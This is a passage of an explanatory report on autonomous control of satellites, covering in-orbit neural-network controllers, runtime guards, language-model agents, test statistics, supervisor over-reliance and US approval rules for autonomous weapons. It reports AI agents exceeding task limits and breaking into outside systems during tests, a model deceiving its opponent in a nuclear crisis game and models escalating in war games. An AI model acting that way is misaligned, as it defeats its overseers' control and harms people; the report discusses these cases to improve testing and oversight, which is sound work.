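The team had trained the network entirely in simulation. They rewarded it for reducing the pointing error, later penalised it for turning too fast, and varied the simulated satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% so that the policy would not depend on exact values. The real satellite still differed from the simulated one. Its wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting. One repeated manoeuvre, which took 36 to 38 seconds in simulation, took 44 to 96 seconds in orbit.

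The network nevertheless settled within one degree in all 13 manoeuvres of two December experiments. InnoCube's ordinary controller did so in 5 of 13, though nobody had tuned it for such accuracy. All these figures give orientation relative to a starting position, because the satellite used only its gyroscopes and could not precisely measure where it was pointing.

A trained network of this kind gives the same output for the same input, but nobody can test every combination of 39 continuously varying inputs. Good results in 13 manoeuvres therefore do not guarantee a good result in the next one. Djebko and colleagues call for more research on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software stays within set limits.

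Meanwhile they relied on a runtime guard called a Safety Cage, which compared telemetry with fixed limits, such as a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second. If the satellite exceeded a limit, the guard would switch off the controller and send the wheels no further commands. This was safe for InnoCube because its solar panels collect enough power even while it tumbles. A communications satellite in the path of an approaching object can't safely do nothing, so its guard also needs a backup action to take once the controller is off.

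### The AFRL flight and the claim to be first

The flight that AFRL announced in July 2026 was a similar test. The team trained the neural network by reinforcement learning, tested it in simulation and in the laboratory, and then sent it by radio to a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. Within a single orbit, the network steered the satellite towards its mission objective and avoided hazardous conditions.

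AFRL's headline refers to control of the "satellite bus", but the release describes control only of the satellite's orientation. Mediasat widened the claim to include control of its power, communications and heat.

The flight also carried two protective systems. A *watchdog* detects when the network is approaching a situation that nobody has verified, and can hand over to a backup. *Guardrails* monitor the vehicle and the network's outputs, and intervene near preset limits. AFRL reports that both ran in "shadow mode", which Infobae explains as recording what they would have done without taking control. This is a sensible first step, because a faulty guard can itself endanger a satellite, but it means that neither system was protecting the spacecraft during the test. Würzburg's guard could intervene but never needed to, so neither flight has shown a guard protecting a satellite from a bad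 command.

Infobae wrongly called the American test the first time that artificial intelligence had directly controlled an essential function of a spacecraft, since Remote Agent commanded Deep Space 1 in 1999. AFRL did not make that claim in its release. The Würzburg team, which has published its telemetry, ran its first test nine months before AFRL's announcement. AFRL gave no flight date, so the order of the two flights is not strictly proven, but it described its own as recent. Djebko and colleagues claim only the first successful AI-based attitude controller in orbit. They mention an earlier European attempt on the OPS-SAT satellite, in which the AI had full control only in simulation and ground tests.

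A month later, Shield AI (2026) announced the flight of Hivemind on a NOVI satellite. Military Periscope's *Shield AI and Sedaro Test Artificial Intelligence on NOVI Satellite* (2026) reports 189 commands in 24 hours, covering imagery, spacecraft health and pointing. This is a wider range of tasks than in either of the other tests. However, the figure comes from the company and doesn't show how many commands were right or how many a person could have stopped.

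### Language models that plan and call tools

A language-model agent, like the one in the German Aerospace Center's experiment, works in a loop. It writes a next step, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It can respond to situations that no programmer listed, but nobody can guarantee that it will answer in time, or that a small change in the wording of its input won't change its answer. The firmest limit on the agent is its set of tools, because an agent with no tool for firing thrusters cannot fire them, whatever text it produces.

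Mousist (2025), in *ASTREA*, tested such an agent on a computer mounted outside the International Space Station. A controller trained by reinforcement learning adjusted 15 of the computer's 16 processor cores to get as much work done as possible without exceeding 57 °C. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters ran on the remaining core and received summaries of the controller's performance. It could change only one setting, how much the controller experimented with untried actions, and only through a few fixed tools. The computer had no AI chip, and in ground measurements the model took between 40 seconds and more than eight minutes to answer.

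At first the model reviewed the controller every 15 minutes and apparently made performance worse. The computer exceeded its temperature limit 82 times on average, compared with 66 without the model, and processor use fell from 40% to 23%. The station moves between sunlight and shadow about every 45 minutes, so some advice was out of date when it arrived. Mousist then lengthened the interval to 90 minutes, the length of one orbit. Temperature violations fell to 22 and processor use rose to 48%.

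The increase from 66 to 82 could be chance, as it is smaller than the usual variation between runs, but the drop to 22 is harder to attribute to chance. The method worked because each orbit heats the station in much the same way as the last, so old advice was still useful, but an approaching spacecraft does not provide that repetition.

In *SatOps-Decision*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the delay with a model that scores a supplied list of answers instead of writing text. One of its tasks is to decide whether a satellite may switch to a backup radio link. The rule allows a switch only if the main link is down, the backup is ready, enough energy will remain, the data will still be fresh when the answer arrives, and the switch will finish before the contact window closes.

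In one example, the data are 10 seconds old and are valid for up to 12 seconds. Deciding takes half a second, so they are still valid when the decision is made. The switch takes 7 seconds and needs a 6-second margin. Including the decision time, the total is 13.5 seconds, which fits within the 19 seconds that the window stays open. The right decision is therefore to switch, though it would be to wait if the backup were not ready.

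On a desktop computer with an Apple M6 chip, the model typically answered in 90 milliseconds, compared with 494 for a small language model that wrote out its answer. Nothing ran in orbit, and all the questions were synthetic. Training on this material doubled the model's accuracy to 85%, but the trained model approved 42% of the switches that the rules forbade. A fixed checker that could only veto proposals raised accuracy to 93%.

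The checker could not supply good actions that the model failed to propose. In a separate simulation of 24 incidents, the trained model restored service in four or five, while the untrained model restored it in eight with the same checker. Exact hand-written rules answered all the main test questions correctly. Where people can write the complete rule, as they could here, a learned model adds little benefit and introduces new kinds of error.

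### China's Air Target Agent System

Coverage of a Chinese project shows why reports about agents need careful reading. *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) reports on the Air Target Agent System, which is connected with an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DonanımHaber's *Çin, uydu verilerini analiz edip otonom hedefleme yapabilen yapay zekâ sistemini tanıttı*, a secondary account that cites Kong's report, says the system can find targets and act without human intervention.

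The tasks it describes are all image analysis. When asked about activity at a port, the language model divides the work into detecting ships, classifying them, examining the piers and forecasting traffic, and assigns each task to a specialised program. In one test, a target-recognition program stopped because its graphics processor was busy, and the system switched to another model and finished the job. The software runs on Huawei's Ascend processors. Nothing in this description involves steering a satellite or releasing a weapon, and there is no confirmation that any of the software has run in orbit.

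The switch between recognition models would still concern a military reviewer. If a commander approved the system because one model was accurate enough, an unannounced change to another would undermine that approval. The fixed tree should list the permitted substitutes, and the log should record which model produced each result.

### Proposing, permitting and blocking

On the communications satellite, an agent could read the visitor's track and propose the size, direction and time of a burn. The fixed tree would then check whether the commander's conditions for any burn were met. The runtime guard would check the command itself, including its size, its direction, the number of burns already made and the path ahead. Flight software would open the thruster valves only after both checks.

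The agent is optional here, because a short calculation can find the smallest burn that gives 10 km of clearance. It would be worth adding only if it did more, such as choosing the burn direction that disturbed the satellite's users least.

The agent's answer would also need a deadline. With a limit of 2.5 m/s, the satellite can get 10 km of clearance only if it acts before the visitor comes within about 22.4 km. The visitor reaches that distance nearly nine minutes after crossing the 25 km threshold. Since the burn builds up speed gradually over six minutes, it has to start about three minutes earlier, which leaves the agent less than six minutes to answer. Mousist's model sometimes needed more than eight minutes. The tree should therefore calculate its own burn first and use it if the agent has not answered within, say, two minutes.

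### The tree for the close approach

The following tree needs no agent. It assumes that the satellite's radar measures the visitor's range and closing speed separately. Its thresholds come from the invented rule of engagement, and it permits only watching, warning and moving away.

```
INPUTS, every 10 seconds: range; closing speed; time since the
last valid command; catalogue and its age; order and its expiry;
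burns already used

1. New valid command?
     YES: obey it and cancel the permission to burn.
2. Unidentified object within 50 km and closing?
   (no match in a catalogue less than 48 hours old)
     NO:  continue normal service.
     YES: turn the sensor towards it and send the warning.
3. Link lost?
   (no valid command for 20 minutes on either receiver)
     NO:  ask the operator and wait.
4. Are all of these true?
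     - the commander's order has not expired
     - the range is 25 km or less
     - 5 readings over 10 minutes predict a pass within 10 km
     - the satellite has not yet used its one burn
     NO:  SAFE DEFAULT
5. Calculate the smallest burn, at right angles to the orbital
   plane, that gives 10 km of clearance.
     Larger than 2.5 m/s:  SAFE DEFAULT
     New path within 5 km of a catalogued object in the
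     next 24 hours:        SAFE DEFAULT
6. Repeat the warning, burn once, and mark the burn as used.

SAFE DEFAULT: hold position, keep the service running, keep
watching and warning. Do not burn.

LOG, at every change of branch: time, answers, raw readings,
software version, order number, command sent or blocked
```

The question about a new command comes first so that a person who regains the link can override everything below it in the tree. Jamming the satellite's receivers does not stop its transmitter from working, so the control centre may receive the warning even when it can't reply.

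The satellite holds position by default because the commander has approved no other action. This is not always safe, because the satellite may be lost if the visitor is an attacker.

### A false range and an interrupted burn

The InnoCube satellite had a sensor error on 15 December 2025, when the measured speed of one reaction wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute. The satellite's orientation did not change, so Djebko and colleagues concluded that the wheel had not sped up.

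The visitor's measured range could jump in the same way. Some radars can attribute one pulse's echo to the next pulse, which makes an object appear closer by a fixed distance. Suppose this happens 20 minutes into the jamming, when the visitor is 44 km away, and the reading drops to 28 km. Ten minutes later, the radar reads 25 km, while the true distance is 41 km. The last five readings are consistent with one another, so the tree triggers its 2.2 m/s burn 53 minutes too early.

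The visitor then passes about 16 km away, and the satellite has used more fuel than it needed. More importantly, the commander has lost nearly an hour in which the link might have returned. A log of only the tree's answers would show no error, because every condition was true according to the radar. The raw readings reveal the error, because the range fell by 16 km in ten seconds (1,600 m/s) while the separately measured closing speed stayed at 5 m/s. A runtime guard that used the same false range would have allowed the burn. The remedy is to add a question to the tree that checks whether the change in range matches the closing speed.

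The second failure can happen with every sensor working. Many satellites carry older fault-protection software that watches for stuck thruster valves. Suppose routine burns on this satellite never last more than 150 seconds, and engineers set the alarm to 180 seconds years before anybody thought of autonomous evasion. The tree commands a burn of 330 seconds. After 180 seconds, the fault software closes the valves and puts the satellite into safe mode. The satellite has gained 1.2 m/s instead of 2.2 m/s, and the visitor passes less than 6 km away.

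Here the tree's log records a burn of 2.2 m/s, while the propulsion telemetry shows that the valves closed early and the fault log contains a stuck-valve alarm. An investigator has to align the three records by time to see what happened. Testing the tree's 256 combinations would not have found the problem, because it arises from the interaction between two programs that each worked as designed. The engineers should have tested the programs together, raised the time limit for authorised burns, and made the tree confirm the change in speed before recording success.

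Situations like this are the best argument for an agent. Mousist argues that conventional software cannot improvise because it leaves out whatever its designers did not consider. An agent with access to all three records might detect that the burn had ended early and propose another to make up the difference. But the guard would block it, because the order allows only one burn. A commander who wants to allow this could instead authorise a total change of speed, split across as many burns as necessary. However, a faulty agent could then waste the whole allowance in small burns that each pass the guard.

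## Testing the system and judging the evidence

The interrupted burn would pass every check of the decision tree's logic and fail the first time the satellite needed it. Tests should find such faults in the laboratory, where they take an afternoon to fix. They must also produce numbers a commander can rely on, but many published figures for autonomous systems support weaker conclusions than they seem to.

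### Five stages, from simulation to full authority

Testers normally give a system more authority only after it has passed at a lower level. A possible sequence for the communications satellite follows, in which "full authority" covers only the decisions that the commander has delegated.

| Stage | What the software can do | What the team must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Command a modelled satellite | Correct choices for all 256 combinations of conditions and for thousands of varied approaches, including ones with sensor faults |
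| Hardware in the loop | Command real flight equipment on the ground | The same results with real delays and all the other flight software running |
| Shadow mode in orbit | Record its decisions without carrying them out | An explanation for every trigger and every disagreement with the operators |
| Limited authority | Turn sensors, and make small burns that a person can veto | Burns with the predicted effect, a guard that blocks bad commands, and supervisors who notice planted errors |
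| Full authority | Use every delegated decision, even without a link | Continued good results, which the commander reviews at each renewal |

A simulation can only reveal faults that its models allow for. *Hardware-in-the-loop* testing connects the real flight computer, and as many real sensors and thruster controllers as possible, to a simulator that feeds them the signals they would receive in orbit. This testing should reveal the interrupted burn, provided the old fault-protection software is also running. A team might switch that software off because it keeps stopping the tests, and would then miss the fault.

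Shadow mode, which AFRL used for its protective systems, adds real sensor noise and real traffic. But the satellite never carries out the burn, so testers can't see what would have happened after it. They can see this only once the system has limited authority. One of the customer's own inspection satellites could then act as the visitor, and operators could withhold commands for three hours to imitate jamming. Testers can also order a burn of 3 m/s with the thruster valves isolated and confirm that the guard blocks it.

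The team should write down the pass criteria before each stage begins, because managers of a late programme will be tempted to explain failures away. After any change to the software, the team should test it in simulation again, since the old results came from a different version. Official test requirements may add conditions.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level of confidence, set that chance to 5%:

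(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a run of this length without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. The exact equation is better for small numbers of trials. It shows that InnoCube's 13 successful manoeuvres are compatible with a failure rate as high as 21%.

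A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the team would need roughly 4,700 trials to support the same 0.1%. Engineers who fix the fault have a new program, so they can't just drop the failure from the old count and need 3,000 new trials without a failure.

The bound on the failure rate depends on the number of independent trials, which is easy to overlook. The tree for the close approach runs every ten seconds, or about 3.2 million times a year. A supplier could present a year in shadow mode as 3.2 million trials without a failure, which would put the failure rate below one in a million. But nearly all of those cycles repeat the one before, with the same sensors and often the same objects in view. If only twelve spacecraft came close during the year, the record contains about twelve independent trials of the decision that matters, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 22%.

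The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Three thousand simulated approaches at different speeds and from different directions would reveal nothing about the false range reading if the simulated radar never matches an echo to the wrong pulse. A reviewer should therefore check how the team chose its trials before considering how many it ran.

### Why most alarms would be false

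A single failure rate hides the difference between missing an attack and inventing one. Suppose that one close approach in 10,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 99% of the hostile approaches and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A million approaches would give these results:

| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 |

The detector raises 10,098 alarms, of which 99 (about 1%) are correct, yet its supplier could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate.

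In Durrett's article, Horack tolerates false positives in astronomy but not in weapons use. That distinction matters here, where 99 alarms in 100 are false. A false alarm that only turns a sensor wastes a few minutes of observation, while one that triggers jamming jams somebody who has done nothing. Evasion falls between the two because each false alarm wastes fuel.

The detector could flag only about one harmless approach in 10,000 if half its alarms were to be correct, and only one in 91,000 if nine out of ten were. Under the 3/n rule, testers would need about 270,000 harmless approaches without a false alarm to demonstrate the second rate, far more than one satellite will ever meet. Simulation can provide that many, but someone then has to show that the simulated approaches resemble real ones.

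Adding a second detector with the same error rates makes alarms much more reliable if the two detectors' mistakes are independent. When both must agree, about half of the alarms are right, and the pair still catches 98% of attacks. Two detectors that use the same radar aren't independent, because a false range would cause errors in both.

The proportion of approaches that are hostile is an assumption, and it changes with events. If one approach in 100 were hostile during a crisis, half of the original detector's alarms would be correct, even with no improvement to the detector. An officer would face the same odds, so replacing the detector with an officer doesn't remove the problem. But the officer can look for further evidence, such as a call from the approaching satellite's owner, before taking any irreversible action.

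### Planning agents on satellite problems

*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant public test of language-model agents for space missions, tests planning. It gave five agent systems 35 problems in seven families, including scheduling images, sharing ground antennas and placing relay satellites. Each agent received the mission files, documentation and software libraries, and had two hours on a desktop-class computer to write planning code and submit a plan. A separate program, the *verifier*, recalculated each plan's geometry, timing and resources. It rejected plans that broke a constraint and scored the rest by how much of the mission they achieved.

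Two of the five systems produced valid plans for all 35 problems. By the exact formula, that record is still compatible with a failure rate of about 8%, even if the problems were a fair sample of real missions. Across all 175 runs, 12.6% produced an invalid plan, and another 9.1% produced a plan that was valid but worthless, as an empty schedule can be.

A customer who asked only for the share of valid plans would have ranked two systems joint first, because all their plans were valid. One of them scored 0.25 in stereo imaging, where the best specialised solvers averaged 96. The task was to photograph places from two angles so that the images could be combined into a view with depth. Each of the agent's photographs was permissible, but they often did not form usable pairs.

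In another stereo-imaging run, an agent misunderstood the task and wrote its own program to check its plan. The program found no problems because it contained the same misunderstanding as the plan, which the verifier rejected. This is a strong argument for having different people write the runtime guard. Some of the stereo failures also occurred because the instructions did not make clear which sideways direction was positive. That is partly the testers' fault, but operational documents contain ambiguities too, and a burn with the wrong sign could take the satellite towards the visitor.

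The best agent also outscored the specialised solvers in four of the seven families, often by comparing its own code with the verifier's results and correcting the code. Models released since may do better. Wang and colleagues nevertheless advise against relying directly on current agents in operations, and call for expert review, independent verification and human authority over decisions. The two-hour time limit also suits planning much better than defence, since it is nearly as long as the whole close approach.

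### Language models in crisis games

A planning agent that fails usually wastes an opportunity, but an agent that chooses between moving and jamming could start a confrontation. The nearest public evidence on that kind of choice comes from simulated crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes two early studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China scenario. Both studies used models that are now old.

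Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The list of actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

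In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't attribute the whole change to the deadlines. Testers should still take the result seriously, because a satellite agent would face deadlines in the situations that matter most, and a test without them might not show how it would behave.

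*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently models answer the same question. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for one model to 23% for another. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when that country was North Korea.

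Neither study involved satellites, and both used general-purpose models that had not been trained for a command role. Nobody proposes to give a communications satellite nuclear options, either. A figure like 23% should therefore not be taken as an estimate of how often a satellite agent would escalate. The method is more useful than the numbers. If an agent is to choose among "turn", "move" and "jam", testers should run each approach many times, reorder the options, reword the sensor report and add a deadline. They should check individual runs as well as the average, because an agent that recommends moving on four runs and jamming on the fifth can have an acceptable average even though the fifth recommendation is unacceptable.

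During 2026, leading AI companies disclosed that general-purpose agents had exceeded the limits of their tasks, in some cases by breaking into outside computer systems during tests. Those agents could write code and reach a network. The findings hardly apply to a fixed tree, or to a neural network that only sets the torque of three wheels, because such software cannot do anything else. They apply much more to a language-model agent in the control centre, which may hold passwords and can call many tools. Testers should give such an agent a task that it cannot finish within its limits, and see whether it stops and reports the problem or tries to get around the limits.

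### Fast plans and human planners

The US Air Force has compared software with people in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The software is advisory and writes *courses of action*, which are alternative plans for a problem such as striking a set of targets.

In the second experiment, in 2025, human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said some of the software's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives a more favourable account. It reports that the software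 was about as accurate as people, and that a single correction to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The two accounts are compatible if the human planners also made many mistakes.

The Air Force also reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 90% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 600 would be invalid, and a person checking all 6,000 in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each.

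Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official account, that 97% of the best tool's plans in the third experiment were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. But the 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% appears to cover the human planners as a group. Comparing the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew, would have been fairer. Henley doesn't give the number of plans, so readers can't calculate how uncertain either percentage is.

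Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material under deliberate stress, using unclassified data instead of the systems they knew. The company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted the briefing material so that its software could read it. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The experiment is decent evidence that software handles a mass of unfamiliar information better than stressed people do, but a satellite crew working on its own spacecraft is in a very different position.

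In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in a chain: one identified objects, the next matched them with available forces, and the last wrote plans. One captain said his team could complete five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, but analysis of the data was still under way. Chains need separate scrutiny because errors accumulate. If each of three tools is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only about 86% of the time.

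A Space Force Guardian led the crew in the next experiment, in July. The organisers compared runs with and without the companies' tools, which is the right design for measuring what the tools add. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, claims that a well-designed team of people and software frees operators' mental capacity. It includes no error rates or workload scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the crews used that capacity to catch mistakes.

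### Supervisors as part of the test

If a commander's approval depends on a person who can stop the system, that person needs testing as much as the software does, starting with how far they trust it. One lieutenant in the third DASH experiment told Henley that some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions", and that this made her trust it more. Her trust is reasonable when the output is a draft plan that a person will finish, but no one finishes an evasive burn in that way.

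Too much trust in an automated system can be fatal. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. A Pentagon advisory board later observed that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. The crews were present and could have intervened, so the system was formally under human control.

Testers can measure over-reliance by mixing faulty proposals with sound ones and counting how many of the faulty ones the supervisor stops. If she stops all of 60 planted errors, the 3/n rule puts her miss rate below about 5%, with 95% confidence. But the test will make her look more reliable than she is, because someone who meets 60 errors in a week expects more, and in service she might see one a year. A more realistic test would plant a few errors, unannounced, over many months of ordinary shifts, though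 the result would be less precise.

The planted errors should also be subtle. Suppose one in every 1,000 burns the software proposes is bad, and supervisors stop 90% of planted bad burns. The rate of bad burns that get through will be one in 10,000 only if supervisors catch the software's real mistakes as often as the planted ones. If the real mistakes look plausible, as Claude said they did in the second DASH experiment, the rate could be close to one in 1,000.

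Attention fades quickly when nothing happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for rare double jumps, and within half an hour they began to miss more of them. A supervisor who has seen no alarm for three months has a much harder job. Short watches, practice alarms and some real work on the satellites help supervisors stay alert.

The number of satellites one person can watch depends less on the average workload than on the busiest hour. Suppose each of 50 satellites raises one alert a day and a proper review takes ten minutes. One person on an eight-hour shift then handles about 17 alerts, which takes a little over a third of the shift. But if 20 satellites announce evasive burns at once, each with the 1,000-second veto window described earlier, that person can complete only one review before the windows close, and the other 19 burns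 go ahead unreviewed.

Cunio, in Durrett's article, suggests sizing the team for the largest number of satellites that could need attention at short notice. Solar storms can cause many alerts at once, and an adversary can do so deliberately. The team could therefore need 20 trained people on call, which would cancel much of the saving expected from autonomy. A customer who won't pay for them should stop counting the veto as a safeguard when many satellites need attention at once, and should assess the burns in that situation as fully autonomous.

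### An opponent who looks for the weak point

The 3/n rule assumes that conditions arise by chance, but an adversary chooses them. A system that fails in only 0.1% of randomly chosen approaches may fail every time against an adversary who has found an approach that defeats it. Random trials can't measure how hard that approach is to find, however many are run.

Training against a realistic opponent is a partial remedy. *Slingshot to embed AI agent in US Space Force space warfare training* (Oxford, 2026) reports that Slingshot Aerospace, an American company that tracks satellites, has a $27 million contract to build its TALOS agent into the Space Force's training systems over 18 months. TALOS uses *behaviour cloning*, meaning it learns to imitate recorded manoeuvres of real spacecraft. The Space Force has already tried it as an opponent in exercises. The company says TALOS adapts during a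 scenario instead of following a script, but the article gives no measurements of how realistic it is or how much the crews improved.

An opponent of this kind could fly thousands of approaches against the decision tree and would probably expose faults that engineers had not imagined. But it learns only from what sensors have already recorded other states doing, and a state that has prepared a new tactic for wartime has good reason not to practise it where others can observe it. Testers can supplement imitation with a program trained by reinforcement learning to get past the tree, and with a *red team*, a group of people assigned to defeat the system. Any successful attack reveals a real weakness, but if both fail, testers know only that these attackers failed in the time they had.

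One of Payne's games included a deception that needed no technical trick. GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, often after threatening stronger action, and Gemini predicted from this record that its opponent would stay below the nuclear threshold. On the next turn GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which a random accident in the game then raised to full-scale nuclear war. An adversary in orbit could do something similar by sending a spacecraft past at 12 km every month until the other side's analysts, or an agent that learns from experience, treated it as routine. A fixed tree's responses would not change with repetition, but each visit could help the adversary work out its thresholds.

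A commander can make the thresholds harder to discover by changing them from time to time within a range the team has tested. If approaching satellites repeatedly stop at 26 km, just outside the 25 km trigger, their operators may already know the threshold. A reviewer is likely to notice this pattern only by comparing the logs of many approaches.

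## How the United States approves autonomous functions in military space systems

A system that passes its tests still needs government approval. The main rule for autonomy in American weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest publicly known version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons but not unarmed machines, so a satellite that can turn, move and jam may need a different approval for each function.

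### Whether the 2023 text still stands

The 2023 directive still appears to be in force, although its replacement is overdue. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, on artificial intelligence in national security. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September.

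The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) lists its directives in an official register, *DoW Issuances*. In mid-August 2026 the register listed Directive 3000.09 with a date of 25 January 2023 and no later change, although it recorded changes to other directives as late as June. Public reporting up to early December mentions no new version, though an unreported one could exist. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees of Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, but doesn't require it to tell the public. A programme office should therefore check the register on the day it applies for approval. An office starting development now may well face later reviews under different wording.

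### From definition to signature

The directive defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It counts as autonomous even if an operator can watch and override it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group, but all aircraft of a given model are not.

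The directive classifies a weapon by who selects the target, regardless of the type of software. If an officer picks one satellite from the catalogue and the software decides when to jam it, the jammer is semi-autonomous. If she lets it jam any unidentified spacecraft within 25 km, she has only described a class, and the software selects the target. The jammer is then autonomous, even if its software is a fixed tree of eight questions. A language-model agent that planned a whole attack on a satellite chosen by an officer would be semi-autonomous.

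Unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons fall outside the directive altogether. Four kinds of weapon fall within it but do not need *senior review*, which is approval by three of the Pentagon's highest officials:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons for the local defence of crewed platforms, or of installations with people in them, against objects such as missiles that arrive very fast or in large numbers;
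- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against objects;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only to objects.

*Operator-supervised* means that people can step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Exempt weapons must still have realistic tests and a legal review. The directive also calls for a written record of why a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding. Anyone checking whether a programme followed the rules should ask for that record first.

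Other autonomous weapons need senior review twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, doctrine and training allow for it |
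| Control in use | The weapon finishes within the intended time and area, or else stops or consults an operator | Trained operators can understand the weapon and switch it on and off |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests | Results under realistic conditions, and proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Failures | The design makes them unlikely and limits the harm | Protections are working, and someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
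| Law | A preliminary legal review | A complete legal review |

Two of these conditions are difficult to meet when a satellite has lost its link. It can't consult an operator, so a weapon that can't finish as intended has to stop. Engineers also can't reprogram it until the link returns, even if they write the correction quickly.

Formal development begins fairly late, after the preliminary design review that ends the risk-reduction phase or, for the largest programmes, at an acquisition decision called Milestone B. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the directive, told reporters in 2023 that it does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense. Fielding means operational use, as opposed to tests and experiments. The difference is easy to see with most weapons because troops receive the equipment. But a weapon satellite launched as an experiment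 is already in orbit when the experiment ends, and could enter service without any change that an outsider would notice. The fielding review has to take place before the satellite enters service.

A software upload can also make an earlier approval obsolete. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. The directive doesn't define the word, so the programme office is the first to judge whether its own update is substantial.

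In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review. The authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not define "appropriate", but it requires controls that trained operators can understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The people who authorise or operate the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

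DoD Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version never mentioned a "human in the loop", and the 2023 version doesn't either. A commander can therefore exercise judgement beforehand by choosing the area, the duration and the kind of target. This resembles the pre-approved activities in Space Force doctrine, and it suits a satellite that may lose contact. The weakness is that the three officials who approve a system can end up deciding what counts as an "appropriate" level of human judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of such weapons.

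Officials have promised more in public than the directive requires. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was responding to a Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, about unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had approved in April. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous ones.

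The assurance and the doctrine are compatible if one describes the present and the other the future. But a supplier can't design a system to meet the assurance, because nobody has defined a "critical operational decision". Hammett, whose office buys the Space Force's R2C2 software, has said that people cannot be in the loop when a satellite is under attack. He and the Pentagon official can both be right only if defending a satellite at the last moment does not count as a critical operational decision.

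### Collision avoidance, evasion, jamming and interception

The table shows where the 2023 text puts four satellite functions.

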